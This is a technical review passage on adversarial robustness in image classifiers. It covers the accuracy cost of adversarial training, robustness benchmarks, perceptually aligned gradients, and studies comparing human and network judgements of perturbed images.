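Weight on any informative value helps when there is no attack (ε = 0), but under attack, weight on a value where $|a_i|$ is below ε does harm. The faint grid in the earlier example of cats and dogs had a strength of 1/255. At ε = 4/255, each unit of weight on the grid lowers the classifier's worst-case margin by 3/255, while each unit on a visible difference of 40/255 around the ears still raises it by 36/255. The classifier should therefore ignore the grid, even though the grid predicts the class almost perfectly.

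Networks that stop using such patterns are less accurate on unaltered photographs (their "clean accuracy" is lower). In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the clean accuracy of ImageNet networks they had trained with a range of ℓ∞ budgets.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
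|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 63.46 | 59.63 | 52.49 | 42.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 72.05 | 69.10 | 63.86 | 54.53 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97 | 74.65 | 72.35 | 68.41 | 60.82 |

At 4/255, ResNet-18 loses 17 percentage points of accuracy, ResNet-50 loses 12 and the wide network loses 9, so smaller networks lose more. DenseNet-161 falls from 77.37 to 66.12 per cent with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Newer training methods haven't removed the loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points.

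### How robust the best networks are

The usual test on ImageNet is AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The 30 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry, according to Bunzel, dates from 2024. The highest published figure seems to come from outside the leaderboard. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on more than a billion captioned web images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for convolutional networks on a sample of 1,000 validation images.

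| Network | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 71.0 | 42.2 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified first layers | convolutional | 78.1 | 60.5 | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | transformer | 78.8 | 62.1 | Bunzel |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues (2024) |

The Swin-L figure may be slightly too high. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, and according to RobustBench, an attack adapted to it lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent.

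Much of the transformers' lead comes from larger networks and more training data. When Wang and colleagues trained both types with the same recipe, a medium-sized ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet alone slightly beat a comparable ViT under a 20-step PGD attack (54.2 against 53.0 per cent). With larger networks and 400 million extra images, the ViT led by 62.2 to 58.5 per cent. The two types also overlap in design. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports that replacing the first step of these networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers significantly improved robustness.

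Under attack, the best adversarially trained network still changes its label for about 15 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, and the adversarially trained ResNet-101 does so for 41 per cent. An ordinary ResNet changes its label for nearly all such images, though most of the tests on it used twice the perturbation budget.

### Perturbations that resemble their target

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that perturbing an image towards another class on an adversarially trained network produces visible traits of that class, and that people can often take the result for a member of it. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe the result of the same procedure on a standard network as mostly a grainy version of the original.

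This phenomenon is called perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur and colleagues also found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The visible traits are therefore not unique to adversarial training.

Salman and colleagues report that Logan Engstrom and others could approximately reconstruct a picture from a robust network's internal features, but not from a standard network's. Engstrom's group suggested that robust training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, and that its features become more like the ones people use. The features also seem to be more general. When Salman and colleagues froze ImageNet networks and trained only a new last layer for CIFAR-10, the best robust network reached 95.5 per cent accuracy and the best standard one 81.3. On most of the other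 data sets, the best networks had been trained against much smaller perturbations, perhaps because telling similar classes apart requires fine detail.

The pictures differ clearly between the two kinds of network only when the perturbations are large. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) makes the comparison on CIFAR-10 with explicitly large budgets, and at 4/255 a person would see little difference on either kind of network. The contrast is also not absolute, since Zhao and colleagues' attack with no limit on perturbation size produced pictures that partly resembled the target even on an ordinary ResNet-50.

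More robustness doesn't always bring a network's gradients closer to human perception. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measures this alignment instead of judging it by eye. It compares the gradients with a separate estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a natural image. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment.

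### What the four explanations make of this

The feature view predicts the result most directly. Adversarial training penalises reliance on patterns weaker than the perturbation budget, so the remaining patterns are strong enough for people to notice, and an attack has to change those. The view also explains the lost accuracy, since the abandoned patterns helped to classify ordinary photographs. Unrelated wrong labels would then come from features that people don't use, and the wrong labels would become understandable once the network stopped using those features too.

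ResNet-50 loses 12 points of accuracy, which is evidence that the fragile directions are not only flaws of one network, since removing flaws shouldn't reduce accuracy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because smaller networks lose more, which suggests that part of the loss comes from having too little capacity for a harder task. Flaws can also explain how the perturbations look. In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training would push the boundary away in the directions that lead off the surface of natural images. The easiest remaining way to change the label would then be to move along the surface, towards pictures of another class. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes an explanation of this kind, based on robustness to changes off the surface.

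On the superposition view, if adversarial training reduces the overlap between features, an attacker would have to change the target class's own features, which a person might recognise. But evidence from sparse autoencoders is mixed on whether adversarial training has this effect.

The geometric view can explain robustness by smaller gradients alone. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) confirms that robust networks have much smaller gradients. Training that simply penalises large gradients achieved more than 90 per cent of the best methods' robustness on ImageNet, at least in networks with smooth activation functions. The paper also found that robust networks' gradients concentrate on the edges of objects. High-dimensional geometry does not predict this, so explaining the visible traits requires one of the other views as well.

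### Whether robust networks make closer mistakes

An attack with a fixed budget should reach fewer distant classes on a robust network than on a standard one. On a standard ResNet-50, the usual budget of 8/255 covers nearly every class, even though Weng and colleagues found the least likely class 3.6 times as far away as the runner-up. If adversarial training moved the runner-up's boundary out to 4/255 and left that ratio unchanged, the least likely class would be about 14/255 away, and an attack limited to 8/255 could reach only the nearer classes. But the ratio may be lower for robust networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.5 to 2, mostly on defended networks with far fewer classes. That ratio would put an average target at 6/255 to 8/255, just within the budget.

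The evidence on actual labels is indirect. Schwinn and colleagues found a narrow range of wrong labels in robust networks, which fits the prediction, but those labels are not necessarily related.

A direct comparison would also have to account for selection. A robust network changes its label on fewer images, presumably those with the smallest margins, and on such images the second-ranked label is often a plausible alternative. The wrong labels could therefore look closer in meaning to the correct ones even if the network still used the same kind of features. One could avoid this problem by comparing standard and robust networks on the same images, with perturbation budgets chosen so that both fail equally often.

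Classes that look alike can also be far apart in WordNet. A robust network might still confuse brain coral with jackfruit, for example. The feature view predicts that a person could understand the mistake, whatever the semantic distance.

### Perturbed pictures shown to people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial examples that transferred strongly between networks also influenced the answers of people who had limited time to look. The researchers treated the human viewer as one more unknown network. They made perturbations that transferred between networks, and adapted the networks to match the first stages of human vision. If people and networks shared no fragile features, these perturbations should have affected people no more than noise does.

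The size of the perturbations limits what can be concluded from this. Perturbations that transfer well usually have to be much larger than those that fool a single network, and larger perturbations can blur an outline or add a visible texture. People may then be responding to features they ordinarily use. The result would still show that strong attacks produce such features, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' explanation of targeted transfer, but it provides little evidence about a change of 1/255 or 2/255 that fools only ResNet-50. Hurried viewers may also rely on a first impression that a longer look would correct.

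Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time pressure and had people choose between two perturbed images. Because both images were perturbed, a general loss of quality would not favour either one. The paper reports that subtle perturbations influence people as well as networks, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

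A forced choice can detect influences far too weak to change what a person would call the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues mention an elephant that a network confidently mislabels as a clock. Imagine two versions of such a photograph, one perturbed towards "clock" and one away from it. Suppose each perturbation shifts a viewer's impression of how clock-like the picture is by a tenth of its normal random variation, in opposite directions. A viewer who has to pick the more clock-like version will choose the first one with probability

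$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1 + 0.1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over thousands of choices, 56 per cent is easy to tell from 50. Yet if someone asked the same viewers what the picture showed, practically all of them would say an elephant.

A person who chooses the "clock" version slightly more often than chance is not seeing a clock, and so hasn't made the network's mistake. But the experiments do count against the simplest explanation, that people don't respond to the network's features at all. At least some of the patterns that move a network towards an unrelated label also affect people, who seem to give them very little weight.

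### Guessing what the network said

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict the label a network gave an image. The images included collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. People reliably agreed with the network across this range. In the first experiment, they actively rejected its label for only 3 of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks give priority to some of the same image features, or at least can do so.

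Much of this evidence comes from images that were made to fool a network and don't resemble any object. Viewers' guesses about these images don't show whether anyone can find a toaster in an altered photograph of a dog that a network labels "toaster".

The answer choices can also make it easy to guess correctly. If a picture contains orange patches and the choices are "orange" and "aeroplane", a person can answer from the colour alone. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) re-examined the agreement and found it weak, with large differences between people and between images. Its five experiments varied the images, the alternative labels, the attack and the training data. When these factors were controlled, agreement fell to near chance. Even when several networks gave the same label with high confidence, people seldom chose it, especially if another option matched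 a superficial feature of the picture.

The two sets of results are compatible. A network may well use image features such as colour and texture, so a guess based on them can be right for a good reason. But these features seldom single out one label among a thousand, as they would have to for the label to count as visible in the picture.

### Pictures that divide robust networks

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw the same boundaries between classes as people. They took four networks adversarially trained at 4/255 (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L) and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator produced the pictures, so they contained object-like forms rather than noise. The search adjusted the generator's input until one network gave a high probability to, say, "lion" and the other to "race car". With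 eight classes and all six pairs of networks, this yielded 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

| Who predicts a person's answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| The same four, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 other robust networks, average | 67.3 |
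| One other person, average | 81.3 |
| The majority of the nine other people | 85.0 to 86.8 |

The four scores in the first row must average 50 per cent, because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks that disagree about a picture. That average is therefore not evidence against the networks. The finding is that none of the four was closer to people than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers who shared one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent, so a network that saw as people do would have stood out.

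The 17 other networks give a better estimate of the gap, because the researchers didn't use them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. They agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, so the robust networks don't share a single non-human way of classifying the pictures. Agreement would be higher on ordinary photographs, because the researchers made these pictures by searching for disagreements between robust networks.

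This is compatible with the visible traits that Tsipras and colleagues found, because adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the generated pictures can be much farther away. Reznik and colleagues also cite evidence that robust networks are closer to people than standard ones. For example, in an earlier study of digits and CIFAR-10, when a robust and a non-robust network labeled a picture differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

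Still, a robust network can label a picture "race car" when nearly everyone sees a lion, so fragile features can't be the only source of labels that seem wrong to people. Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack were no closer to human judgements. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each network, so they can't say how much of the disagreement would remain if they retrained the same architecture from different starting weights.
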